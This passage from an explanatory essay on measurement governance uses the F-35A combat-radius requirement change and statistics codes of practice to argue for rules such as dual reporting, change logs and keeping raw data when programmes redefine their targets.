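A programme can stay within its cost baseline by delivering less, so overseers also need a record of what it promised to deliver. The F-35A fighter, for example, had to have a combat radius of at least 590 nautical miles, meaning it could fly that far, carry out its mission and return without refuelling. According to FlightGlobal, this was one of seven mandatory requirements, and the programme originally expected to exceed it by about 100 nautical miles.

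By the end of 2010 the estimate had fallen to 584. The Pentagon report quoted in *F-35A Combat Radius May Not Meet Minimum Requirement* (2011) attributed the shortfall to a new estimate of engine bleed, the air an aircraft draws from its engine to run other systems.

On 14 February 2012 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed to change the requirement's assumed flight profile (the heights and speeds at which the aircraft flies). The new profile used less fuel, and the minimum stayed at 590.

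| F-35A combat radius, nautical miles | Old flight profile | New flight profile |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 584 | 613 |
| Against the minimum of 590 | 6 short | 23 over |

Alert 5's *F-35A's combat radius extended to 613nm* describes the change as an increase from 590, but 590 was the requirement; the earlier estimate was 584. If nothing else in the estimate changed between the two dates, the whole gain of 29 nautical miles came from the new profile and not from any improvement in the aircraft.

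The official reasons are hard to judge because the news came from unnamed sources, before the council's chairman had signed the decision. There is a reasonable case for the change. The 1% shortfall was small, given that the estimate relied on uncertain figures for fuel capacity and aircraft performance. Earlier revisions had not always helped the programme, since new assumptions had cut the estimate by about 23 nautical miles in a single year. If pilots would normally fly at more efficient heights and speeds, the new profile may also have been more realistic.

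The case against it rests on the direction and timing of the changes. At the same meeting, the council also made a requirement easier to meet for another version, the F-35B, by allowing it a longer take-off run. A Pentagon board was due to meet a week later to reset the programme's cost and schedule. There was also an alternative. According to the Pentagon's report, realistic modifications could add enough fuel to recover the range, though they would presumably have cost money and added weight.

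The council was outside the office that ran the programme, so this change had a form of outside approval. But its members included the second-in-command of each armed service, and the services wanted the aircraft. They also had reason to care about its range, since their pilots would have to fly it. Outside approval is therefore more reliable when the person giving it is neither harmed by the shortfall nor helped by hiding it.

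Publishing both rows of the table would have answered most of the criticism. Someone planning missions over the Pacific needs to know how far the aircraft can fly on a demanding route, and cannot learn that from "613, requirement met".

### Codes of practice for official statistics

Under the 2018 edition of Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics, since revised, departments were to give advance notice of a change in methods and explain it. They were also to produce a consistent series by applying the new method to earlier years where possible. Each department's chief statistician, not its ministers, had the authority to decide on methods and when to publish.

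The European Statistics Code of Practice, revised in 2017, requires statistical offices to announce major changes of method in advance and to keep their figures comparable over a reasonable period. It gives the head of each office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases.

The British Army's change of definition shows both the value and the limits of such codes. The Ministry of Defence gave notice and kept the old count of regulars as "trade trained". But it did not have to recalculate earlier figures under the new definition, because that requirement applied only "where possible" and its older records did not separate the training phases. Its statisticians were independent only in producing the count, and ministers still set the targets, including the revised ones for the reserves.

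Codes for official statistics also do not cover many of the figures that officials announce. The head of Britain's statistics watchdog could only complain in public letters, after the deadline had passed, about the counting of posted coronavirus test kits.

### A set of rules and their weaknesses

A legislature or board can write most of the following rules into the agreement that funds a programme.

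| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | How a programme can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original baseline beside the current one | A large shortfall built up in small, separately approved steps | Outdated plans stay in view | Cut quantity or capability, or restart under a new name |
| Report under both definitions for a fixed period | Progress that comes only from the new definition | Extra calculation, and sometimes extra testing | Put the better figure in the headline, or collect the old one carelessly |
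| Keep a public change log | Rewording that nobody notices | A few hours for each change | Call an important change a clarification |
| Get sign-off from outside the programme | Managers easing their own targets | Delay | Choose a friendly reviewer, or ask once the change is already in use |
| Keep the raw data | Breaks in series that nobody can repair | Storage, and protection of personal details | Record only a pass or a fail, or classify the data |
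| Set a condition for retiring the old measure | Dropping it when its results turn bad | Work on a figure that few people use | Stop collecting what it needs |

The first rule should be to keep the raw data, because a programme needs it to report results under both the old and new definitions. METR also needed its raw data to correct its time horizons. A programme should store exam marks instead of passes, and dates of exit as well as yearly totals.

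The work involved in dual reporting varies a lot with how the measure changes. If the electricians' programme lowers its pass mark from 70 to 60, it can calculate both pass rates from the same marks with almost no extra work. If it replaces the exam, somebody has to run both the old and new exams. A random 200 of the 800 trainees could sit the old exam as well, and their results would estimate the old pass rate to within about six percentage points.

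A change log should record the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, who made the decision and when, and which results they had already seen. Clinical trial registries and version numbers for AI benchmarks provide some of this information. Each entry should also estimate how much the change affects the latest result. Anthropic's changelog, for example, did not give the number of employees its new security wording excluded.

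The condition for retiring a measure needs the most careful drafting. The electricians' programme might agree in advance to publish both pass rates for at least two years, and to drop the old one only if:

- the gap between the two rates has changed by less than three points;
- the old rate has not fallen;
- an outside examiner has approved a target for the new rate that is as demanding as the old target.

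In the programme's first two years, the old rate fell from 40% to 38% while the new one stayed at 70%. The gap grew from 30 points to 32, which meets the first condition, but the programme would have to keep publishing the old rate because it fell. A rule based only on the size of the gap would have let officials drop the old measure just as it showed a decline.

### The objection that rules preserve bad measures

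Officials may object that such rules keep them using measures that no longer work. An exam that has become predictable rewards drilling for as long as the programme keeps it. Managers who know that a measure will not change have more time to learn how to game it. A twelve-year-old cost baseline may describe an aircraft that nobody still plans to build.

Dual reporting answers much of this because it lets the programme change at once. Officials can use the new measure for decisions and bonuses from the first day, and keep the old one only for comparison. They also have much less reason to game the old measure once money and promotion no longer depend on it. The Nunn-McCurdy rules work similarly, since managers can plan around a realistic current baseline while Congress still sees the original.

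A programme with two figures can choose whichever looks better each year, so it has to declare in advance which one counts towards the target. The old measure also becomes less reliable after people stop working towards it. If training centres no longer drill the old exam's twelve tasks, scores on it may fall even though the trainees are just as good at wiring a house. The new measure could then unfairly look like a cover for decline, which is a good reason to limit the period of overlap.

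A few measures do so much harm that officials should stop collecting them immediately, accept the break in the data series and keep the existing records. In Vietnam, for example, more people might have died if commanders had kept judging units by the body count for two more years to preserve the series.
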